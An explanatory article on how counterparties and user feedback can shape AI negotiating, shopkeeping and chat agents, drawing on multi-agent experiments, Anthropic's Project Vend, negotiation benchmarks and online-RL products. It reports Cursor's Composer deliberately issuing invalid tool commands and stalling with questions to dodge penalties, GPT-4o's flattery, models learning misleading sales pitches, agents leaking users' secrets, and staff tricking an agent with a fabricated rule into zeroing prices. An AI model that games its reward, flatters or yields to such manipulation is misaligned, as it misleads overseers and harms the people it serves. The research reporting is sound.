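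Fixed weights also don't prevent a model from adapting to what it reads. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, one agent learned to extort another by exploiting how the other adapted within a single game of 100 rounds. The agents were small networks trained on the prisoner's dilemma, not general language models. In the main experiment, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents with random fixed strategies, and had to work out from their moves which kind it was facing.

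Agents trained in this way ended up cooperating. They defected instead if the researchers told them whom they were facing or removed the opponents with fixed strategies. Having to infer the opponent's strategy made the agents adapt quickly, so each could extort the other and push it towards cooperation. The researchers note that language models also adapt to their context and learn from varied examples. An agent whose owner never updates its weights might therefore still be open to shaping during a long conversation.

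### Training agents to return cooperation

Piche and colleagues also looked for a way to train a language model to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not achieve this. When they used it to train several open models against copies of themselves, the agents told the truth about their hands in Trust-and-Split, but then each claimed all the coins.

LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. The researchers instead adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It relies on a move's advantage, which is how much better the move turned out than the average to be expected in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

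A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k, A₂ is the other player's advantage, γ makes older rounds count for less, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well recently, the term in brackets is positive and training reinforces moves that help the other player. If it has done badly, training reinforces moves that hurt the other player. The agent thus learns to return both good and bad treatment.

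The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents come from ordinary training, and the researchers trained the cooperative ones to raise the players' combined reward.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
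| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little to greedy agents, although they took some advantage of purely cooperative ones. Piche and colleagues also fixed the weights of an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible from it. The fixed agent punished greed and resumed cooperating once the new agent did. This steered the new agent towards learning to cooperate, which was good for both.

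This protection has only passed a test in which the agent had stopped learning. A shaper like Garcia Segura and colleagues' might gradually train the agent out of punishing greed if the agent's weights kept changing in response to their deals. The training also requires the other player's advantages. A developer has these when it trains copies of its own model together, but would not have them for a rival's agent. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. With the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed replies.

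## AI shopkeepers and negotiators that meet the same people again

Language models that run shops or negotiate for people usually have fixed weights while they work, so earlier deals can affect them only through the conversation, saved notes or business records such as price lists. Companies and researchers have observed such agents dealing with the same people for weeks and, in simulations, with the same suppliers for a year. The agents often conceded to the other side, but it is harder to show that they learned to do so from earlier deals.

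### Discounts in an office shop

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. Claudius could save notes, because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once.

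Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and giving away some goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius then let many other customers use those discounts to lower the prices it had quoted them. One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

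A frozen copy of the agent would probably have granted many of the same discounts, so most of them seem to have come from persuasion in the moment. The price cuts for other customers depended on earlier deals, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius found those discounts in its notes or customers pointed them out. The company concluded that Claudius "did not reliably learn" from its mistakes, and suspected that its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. If the same plea works every time, customers can keep getting discounts from an agent like this even though it is hard to teach.

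Customers had a lasting effect on what the shop sold. One employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube led to a series of orders for metal objects. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Claudius now had a database of customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and reported to a second agent that acted as chief executive. After the chief executive arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved Claudius's requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks fixed procedures, such as checking costs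 and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than the chief executive did.

Loss-making weeks became rare, but we can't tell from the results how much the customer records helped, because over the same months Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions, and the staff grew tired of pressing for deals. Some staff still persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. In this small way, customers changed how the agent treated everyone else, though they did it by asking rather than by arranging how its deals turned out.

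### The newsroom that stopped paying

Anthropic also gave a shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, whose reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes", according to a passage of the newspaper's article in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*.

Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, invented a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. All the prices in the machine dropped to zero (FlowingData, *AI vending machine gets tested*, 2025). Futurism reported that the test ended after three weeks. The newspaper's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars (reproduced in AI Incident Database, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, 2025), while Toohey's *AI vending machine lost $1,000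 to social engineering* (2025) put it at more than $1,000.

Barry tricked Claudius with a false claim in a single conversation, but the effect lasted because Claudius changed the price list. Later customers could take goods for nothing without persuading anyone. This didn't require the agent to learn anything about its customers. Freezing the agent at that point would not have helped, because the shop would have kept losing money until someone restored the prices.

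The customers probably learned more than the agent did. The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern described how people in the staff's group chat teased Claudius and "collectively tried to outsmart" it. Because they shared the chat, a trick that worked for one person was available to everyone.

### Sixty-nine colleagues and their agents

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then spent up to $100 on colleagues' belongings, and no human was involved until the goods changed hands. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

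Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods based on only one. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

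Participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions.

These results concern skill within a single negotiation. Anthropic compared models and instructions, not earlier and later deals between the same agents. There can't have been many repeat deals to compare. The 69 agents formed 2,346 possible pairs, and each agent made about five deals on average, so most pairs never traded. The survey still suggests a problem for repeated dealing. If owners can't tell that their agent is getting worse prices, they are unlikely to notice a counterparty gradually training it to accept those prices.

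### A year with the same suppliers

A simulated business gives an agent many more chances to learn from one supplier. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 18 models ¥100,000 and had it run up to four online stores for 365 simulated days. Each model played the year five times. It bought stock by chatting with suppliers, of whom 424 were honest and 152 fraudulent. When the record of its work approached a fixed limit, the system deleted the oldest part but preserved up to 20 notes the model had saved. The model needed these notes or its own recent messages to remember what it had paid.

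Each supplier also keeps records of its past sales, which the language model writing its messages can see and mention. But a separate program sets the prices, and it starts every negotiation afresh with the same reservation price, the lowest it will accept, so the supplier can't use the agent's past concessions to charge it more. Fan and colleagues chose this design because a persuasive agent could talk a supplier run entirely by a language model into selling below its reservation price. The benchmark tests whether an agent learns from a stable counterparty, but not whether a counterparty could train the agent.

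One supplier opens by quoting ¥149.81 for an item that the agent can resell for about ¥199.75. The supplier's hidden limit is ¥101.27. If the agent once buys the item for ¥115, the limit can be no higher than that, so the agent should offer no more than ¥115 next time.

The researchers measured how much more agents paid on repeat orders than the best price they had already won from the same supplier for the same item. They divided this overpayment by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. An agent that pays ¥130, then ¥120, then ¥110 gets a low ratio, while paying those prices in reverse gives a high one. A ratio above 1 is worse than random order. The table shows six of the models. Its bargaining column gives the average share the agent won of the gap between the resale price and the supplier's limit in deals with an honest supplier.

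| Model | Average assets at the end of the year | Share of the gap won in bargaining | Share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Overpayment ratio on repeat orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 67% | 18.5% | 1.22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 77% | 3.5% | 1.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 71% | 6.1% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 81% | 0.1% | 1.42 |
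| Gemini 3.5 Flash | ¥190,000 | 78% | 2.1% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 63% | 20.1% | 1.86 |

Sixteen of the 18 models had a ratio above 1, and for 15 of them the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did clearly better than random order. Its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, also built the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. The supplier's opening quote also varied between negotiations, and the researchers did not record it, so they can't say how much it contributed to the rising prices.

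Only 2.1 per cent of the agents' actions involved their notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote any. Fan and colleagues could not tell whether the models lost track of old prices when the system deleted text, failed to write them down, or failed to reason from the information they had.

They also kept returning to suppliers that cheated them. Some fraudulent suppliers charged inflated prices, while others delivered only 60 to 70 per cent of an order or sent defective goods. Of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier more than once, including the first purchase. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers' share of completed negotiations was higher late in the year than early on. The agent received no message identifying which supplier had sent a bad batch. It had a tool for tracing stock to suppliers, but an item's return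 rate combined good and bad deliveries. Good results elsewhere could also hide the losses. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of any model, even though almost a fifth of its spending went to fraudulent suppliers.

### Predicting an opponent from past deals

An agent that can see its whole history doesn't necessarily learn from it either. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiated a sale 20 times, each able to see a record of all the earlier negotiations. The seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, so they had 20 to divide. The researchers gave the models seven styles of instruction in every combination. In most cases, a model earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

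The researchers then added a step before each offer. The agent proposes five possible moves. A separate model reads the history and imitates the opponent, so the system can simulate the rest of the negotiation after each move. The agent then makes the move with the highest simulated reward. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the average reward by about 3.0 when the agent was the buyer and 2.8 when it was the seller, although the margins of error were wide. Letting the model reason for longer instead raised the buyer's average reward by 2.0 but lowered the seller's by 1.5. Neither method changed the model's weights.

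The agent adapts to its opponent but doesn't try to shape it, because each simulation stops at the end of the current negotiation and leaves out how a refusal today might change the opponent's offers next week. The method might also make the agent easier to shape. Liu and colleagues based it on fictitious play, the averaging rule that a shaper exploited in the Top-then-Bottom game. They note that a slightly randomised form of the rule has low regret even against an opponent that changes, but the learner in that game was exploited despite having zero regret.

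A counterparty could therefore offer generous terms for ten negotiations and then demand tougher ones, hoping the agent would still expect generosity. A language model that reads the deals in order might notice the change sooner than a running average would. Liu and colleagues tested their agent against several opponents that adapted to earn more, but those opponents used methods for improving their own bargaining, not for misleading the agent through earlier deals.

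### The price of revealing a limit

What an agent says can also change the terms it gets. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent negotiates for a user over matters such as refunds, deposits and sales. The agent faces each of the benchmark's 252 situations under seven different tactics. A fixed program plays the counterparty and responds to what the agent discloses. If the agent reveals its user's reservation price, the counterparty offers exactly that and doesn't improve on it. If the agent reveals a deadline or a lack of alternatives, the counterparty gives up at most half of what the user could have gained.

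One simple rule-based agent won 70 per cent of the available gain on average. When Liu changed its messages to include a single sentence revealing the reservation price, the agent won nothing. Suppose a user's reservation price is a refund of $425 and a careful agent could get at most $475. An agent that won 70 per cent of the difference would get the user $460, but after the disclosure the user would get $425.

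The 17 open-weight models in the study revealed the reservation price in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. In 48 per cent of all the agreements they reached, the models broke at least one duty to the user, such as keeping a secret or asking for approval. Liu ran the models with their reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

Each negotiation lasts at most ten turns and nothing carries over to the next, so the counterparty can't teach the agent anything lasting. But in repeated dealings, the counterparty could save the $425 figure and offer that amount every time. An agent that learned from its results would then find that asking for more never worked, just as the seller learned that quotes of 10 always failed.

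The program is deliberately harsher than a typical language model. Liu cites Miceli-Barone and co-authors, who found that language models playing the counterparty often fail to exploit a reservation price they know.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A shaper has to predict the other side's responses and use those predictions to its advantage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models could often predict the responses without gaining from them. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers gave each side random priorities and told the buyer, the seller, both or neither which terms mattered most to the other side. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

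When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better than when neither side knew, and the seller did worse. When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148 out of a theoretical maximum of 2, but the seller again did worse than without the information.

The models understood what they were told, and their written reasoning often identified the other side's priorities early and correctly. A seller who knows that a buyer badly wants a luxury interior should offer it in return for something the seller values, such as a higher price. But the models tended to move towards what the other side wanted without gaining enough on their own priorities in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much each side cared about price.

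Cosentino and colleagues also required the models to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Shaping would probably be even harder for these models, because the gain may come weeks after the concession.

### Do newer models shape better?

Cosentino and colleagues repeated their tests with DeepSeek-R1, but both models date from 2025. Stronger models bargain better in some settings, as Opus did against Haiku in Project Deal. *E-Commerce Bench* includes more recent models, and its results don't show steady progress. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 won 65, 81 and 66 per cent of the available gap, and their overpayment ratios on repeat orders were 1.27, 1.42 and 1.31. The Qwen models improved more clearly, with overpayment ratios of 1.86 for Qwen3.5-Plus and 1.33, 1.43 and then 0.83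 for later releases.

These figures measure bargaining and learning, and a model could improve at both without getting better at shaping. The suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* can't learn from one negotiation to the next, so no model could have trained them. To test shaping, researchers would need a counterparty that remembers past negotiations, and would have to check whether the model accepts worse deals early to get better ones later. Until researchers run such a test, it is an open question whether the newest models can shape another agent without special training.

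Special training can produce a shaper, as Garcia Segura and colleagues showed with a much smaller model. But a counterparty may not need a model that can plan. It could use a short program that refuses every quote above 7, and a language model to write the polite messages. The suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* similarly combine a pricing program with a model that writes their messages.

### Precedents, anchors and marks of trust

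Better memory would have helped many of these agents, but their counterparties could also have manipulated it. How a counterparty can exploit a remembered deal depends on how the agent uses that memory.

A deal becomes a precedent when the agent treats its terms as something it owes again. In Anthropic's shop, precedent got some customers lower prices because other people had received discounts. A customer could set a precedent with a small purchase by asking for 25 per cent off a $3 drink, then later ask for "the usual discount" on $200 worth of metal cubes. The first discount costs the shop 75 cents and the second costs it $50. If the agent's notes don't explain why it gave the first discount, it has little basis for refusing the second. Other customers can also profit from the precedent by claiming the same terms.

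A deal becomes an anchor when the next negotiation starts from its price. A low price from an honest supplier can help the agent, because it shows how far that supplier will go. But a supplier could also deliberately set a high first price. Suppose the supplier with a limit of ¥101.27 sells a small first order for ¥145, then lets the agent bargain it down to ¥140 and later ¥135. The agent would record steady progress while still paying about ¥34 more than the supplier would have accepted. The car negotiations suggest that this could work, because the models relied so heavily on the first price they saw. Similarly, an agent in *E-Commerce Bench* still overpays if it bargains a fraudulent supplier all the way down to an inflated lowest price.

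An agent may trust a supplier more after a successful deal and check its next delivery less carefully. A supplier could exploit this by filling ten orders of ¥1,000 perfectly, earning a note that it is reliable, and then delivering only 65 per cent of a ¥20,000 order. The missing goods would be worth ¥7,000, or 70 per cent of what the agent had spent on the first ten orders. If the agent pooled stock from several suppliers, it might not discover which one had cheated.

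The fraudulent suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* follow a fixed script and don't build up trust in this way, yet the agents kept buying from them. The agents may have counted each completed order as a good sign without checking what had arrived. Or they may have forgotten their earlier dealings with the supplier, since most of them barely used their notes.

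## Models trained on the reactions of customers and users

The shop and negotiation agents kept the same weights, so their owners could delete notes or restore a price list to undo most of what customers had done. Some developers train a model's weights on how people react to it, which changes the model for everyone who uses it. How much a counterparty could gain depends on how broadly the model applies what it learns. A model that learned to give one stubborn buyer a discount might give it only to that buyer, give it to every buyer, or become more willing to concede in general.

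### Sales pitches for simulated shoppers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what language models learn from customers' choices, using two open-weight models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, with instructions to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 shoppers with different personalities, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each shopper read both pitches and chose a product.

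In one kind of training, the researchers trained the model to produce more text like the pitch that most shoppers preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it. In the other, they also trained the model to predict what each shopper would say about the two pitches. They then had the trained model compete with the original on 1,024 different products and asked GPT-4o to flag misleading pitches. They repeated the experiment with shoppers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the results for Llama.

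| How the shoppers were described | What the model learned from | Contests won against the original | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biography | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Demographic profile | Winning pitches | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographic profile | Winning pitches and comments | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

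El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different kinds of training, and the 14 per cent is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of those checks flagged the same share before and after training. The evidence is better for shoppers with demographic profiles. With both kinds of feedback, misleading pitches to them rose from about 25 to 37, and every check of the trained model found more than any check of the original.

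One of the trained models described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The training method makes invented details easy to learn because it reinforces everything in a winning pitch, even if shoppers chose the pitch for its tone. The simulated shoppers also never received the goods, so they couldn't discover a false claim that way and react to it. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented details more, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

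To check whether the sales gain was real, El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions for 49 products. People preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent. Only 38 people made these choices, but El and Zou treated each choice as independent, so their statistics somewhat overstate how certain the result is. The participants did not buy anything, so they too had no chance to find out which claims were false.

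Misrepresentation did not always help the models win. When shoppers were described by biography, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91 per cent to 1.27 or 1.43 per cent, depending on the training, but the trained model won barely more than half of its contests with the original. The researchers also trained the models to write campaign statements for voters and posts about news articles for social media users. After training on winning posts and comments, Qwen's posts won 57.5 per cent of their contests, while the share containing figures that were not in the article rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing such figures fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

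El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini itself through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted the sales task but rejected the election task as unsafe.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

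OpenAI updated GPT-4o periodically rather than training it continuously on its users' reactions. It had released five major updates in about a year, each involving new training with several reward signals, which score replies on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and said that changes to memory and newer training data may also have contributed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings alone contributed.

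OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release, and it released the update because users had responded well. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added tests for flattery to its release process and says it will block a release over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

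The simulated shoppers chose the product they preferred, and ChatGPT's users rated replies they liked or disliked. Neither group was trying to train a model, but their reactions helped produce behaviour that was bad for many of them.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured the effect of users' approval more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta AI can add to a reply. They first trained a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot on scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, with different weights on the hearts, and tested each version live on at least a million prompts.

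| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one in the training data. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

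The users rewarded farewells in conversations that were already ending, and the model began saying goodbye in other conversations too. Its tone also became more cheerful. But the extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had also produced most of the hearts in the training data.

### Products that learn from live use

ChatGPT's memory feature, like the notes of Anthropic's shopkeeper, stores information about individual users without changing the model's weights. OpenAI says this memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, so the flattery a user saw might have come from both the weights, which all users share, and that user's stored history.

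The clearest examples of products that quickly update their weights from live use come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trains Tab on these decisions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion that users accept with probability p therefore earns

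0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model learns to stay silent when it expects less than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. At the time, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28 per cent more of those it made, in relative terms.

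Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model for larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the new version before release. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits in their code and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

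Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer began to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this when the share of replies containing edits fell sharply, and changed the reward.

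Other products learn from customers' behaviour less often. Meta used pairs of past Facebook ads that differed only in their text and had different click rates to train a model that writes variations of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-week test in 2024 with about 35,000 advertisers. Advertisers who used the new model got 6.7 per cent more clicks per view than those who used an earlier model that imitated good examples. The researchers used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal.

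| Model | Reactions it learned from | How often people got new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | Accepted and rejected suggestions | About every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | Users' responses to its work | Up to every five hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals | Five major updates in about a year |
| Meta's ad writer, 2024 | Click rates of past ads | Trained on past data before a ten-week test |

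Reinforcement learning in a coding assistant can work without users' reactions. GitHub describes training the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions with scores from a large reasoning model that applies written criteria, so a user who rejected good suggestions would not change those scores.

No developer appears to have announced a negotiating or purchasing agent that updates its weights from live deals, but Cursor's system shows that a company can update a model from live interactions several times a day.

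### What deliberate pressure would add

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a model's reward is harder to game when it comes from real people trying to get work done, because they notice when the model fails them. This is plausible for programmers, who want working code just as Cursor does. But a buyer is pleased when a selling agent gives away too much, and a strategic buyer may act displeased at a fair price.

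Honest users react to whatever a model happens to produce, and their tastes differ, so many of their reactions cancel out. A user trying to shape the model can push in the same direction every time and choose the situations in which to do so. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work with only prompts and votes. A model's answers vary at random, so a user can repeat a request until the desired answer appears, then vote for it. When the researchers trained models on such feedback, a single ordinary user could plant false facts and fake financial news, or make the model more likely to write insecure code. The changes lasted and affected all users.

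When a reaction is rare, one persistent person can have more influence. Meta AI's users give a heart to about one reply in 1,000, so someone who gave one to every reply would supply as many hearts as 1,000 typical users who each sent the same number of messages. Han and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is "occasionally adversarial". They left adversarial examples in the data that trained their heart predictor and relied mainly on the separate safety score to counter them. A safety score might catch a dangerous answer, but it probably wouldn't penalize an overgenerous discount.

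Frequent updates would also let a shaper see the effects of its pressure sooner. The learner in the ShapeLLM experiments went through at least 200 updates. A model on Composer's fastest schedule would reach that number in about six weeks, although feedback from many other users would dilute one shaper's influence.

### Customers who say thank you anyway

A seller can score a deal by its profit, but an agent that handles bookings or complaints may have to infer from the customer's reaction whether it did well. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes 127 trials in which small Qwen models did 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The trials lasted from two weeks to a simulated year and compared different judges.

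The model improved at first when it judged its own work, but then got worse. Kongsilp therefore built a separate judge with fixed weights, which received the user's request and reaction but not the result. The model could not change this judge, but users could mislead it, even unintentionally. People often thank an assistant for trying and then give up on it. One version of the judge scored such thanks as approval, and in three of the five trials that used it, the model's performance collapsed after the first night's training.

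An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In an online shopping task, the simulated users knew whether they had received the right product, and this judge kept four of five models close to the best achievable level for two weeks. Their training examples remained accurate but were scarce, and by day 60 the models had fallen to the level of models that judged themselves. In a customer service task, customers saw only the conversation and could not tell whether the agent had made the change they wanted. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but in 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

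Across 97 of the two-week shopping trials, models whose training examples included a larger share of failures tended to perform worse (rank correlation −0.81). A counterparty could deliberately create such examples with almost no effort by warmly thanking an agent for every unnecessary refund. The agent's owner could prevent this by checking each refund against the records before training on the conversation.

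### How far a lesson spreads

The models in these studies applied what they had learned to new cases of the same task. El and Zou's Llama model wrote more misleading pitches for products it had not seen in training, and Meta's chatbot said goodbye in conversations unlike those in which users had given it hearts. But El and Zou didn't test whether the sales model also became less truthful on other tasks, such as answering a complaint.

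Research on other kinds of training data suggests that training a model on customers' reactions might also change its behaviour in unrelated tasks. El and Zou report that Betley and co-authors found that models fine-tuned on narrow sets of unsafe examples began to act harmfully or deceptively outside that subject. Turner and co-authors produced the same effect by training only a tiny add-on to a model's weights, so even a small update can have broad effects. Kaczér and co-authors reduced the effect by penalising changes from the original model, but this also hurt performance. However, these experiments used examples of unsafe behaviour, and an ordinary price cut is not unsafe. Training on price cuts may be much less likely to change a model's behaviour in unrelated tasks.

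When El and Zou used audiences described by demographic profile, populist language in campaign statements rose by 19 per cent on average. The share of statements with invented figures didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts fell by about 6 per cent. If the training had made the models more dishonest in general, invented figures should have become more common in most of the tests. The results fit better with the models having learned whatever wording each audience liked.

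Long-term training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to what it is taught. Kongsilp found signs that a model loses some of its skills when its training examples cover only a few of them. That study measured task performance, though, so the models' decline over a year isn't evidence that a self-improving agent drifts from its original values.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats the scope of a lesson as a separate problem. It notes that a single message from a user may support several changes, each suited to different conditions, or may not justify any lasting change. When a buyer refuses a quote of 10, for instance, a seller could conclude that it should charge this buyer less, charge less for this product, or charge everyone less. If the model's input identifies the buyer, training can tie the lower price to that buyer. Otherwise, the model can't tell that buyer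 from others who make the same request, so they will get the lower quote too.

No published study appears to have trained a language model on manipulated negotiations and then tested it with other counterparties. Garcia Segura and colleagues, for example, tested each learner only with the shaper that had trained it. Researchers could fill this gap by training one copy of a selling agent with a buyer that refuses a price of 10 and another copy with buyers that accept it. They could then freeze both copies and compare the prices they quote to unfamiliar buyers, first for the same product and then for others. To test for a general readiness to concede, they could also have both copies act as buyers and compare what they pay.

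Such a test might find a problem even where nobody has tried to manipulate an agent. An agent would presumably learn the same habit from honest refusals as from strategic ones, so one trained mostly on sales to poorer customers could undercharge richer ones.

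## Learning rules and deployment choices that limit what a counterparty can teach

An agent's records look the same whether a buyer refused a price because it was too high or to bring it down. The agent's owner can't remove that ambiguity but can limit what a counterparty gains from it, either by choosing a learning rule that is harder to exploit or by restricting what the agent may change in response to its deals.

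### Judging a rule against every possible opponent

An owner usually has to choose a learning rule before knowing which counterparties the agent will face. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues modelled this choice in their paper on Pareto-optimal algorithms. The learner knows its own payoffs but not the shaper's, and commits to a rule. The shaper sees the rule and plays the sequence of actions that earns it the most. One rule Pareto-dominates another if the learner earns at least as much with it against every possible shaper, and clearly more against some. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

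A rule can pass this test and still perform poorly. In the refusing buyer's game, a seller that always quotes 10 and never learns is Pareto-optimal, although it earns nothing from a buyer who values the good at 8. Any rule that lowered its price to 7 for that buyer would also lower it for a buyer who values the good at 12 but acts like the first, so it would earn less from the second buyer. Failing the test is more informative, because it means that another rule would do at least as well against every possible counterparty.

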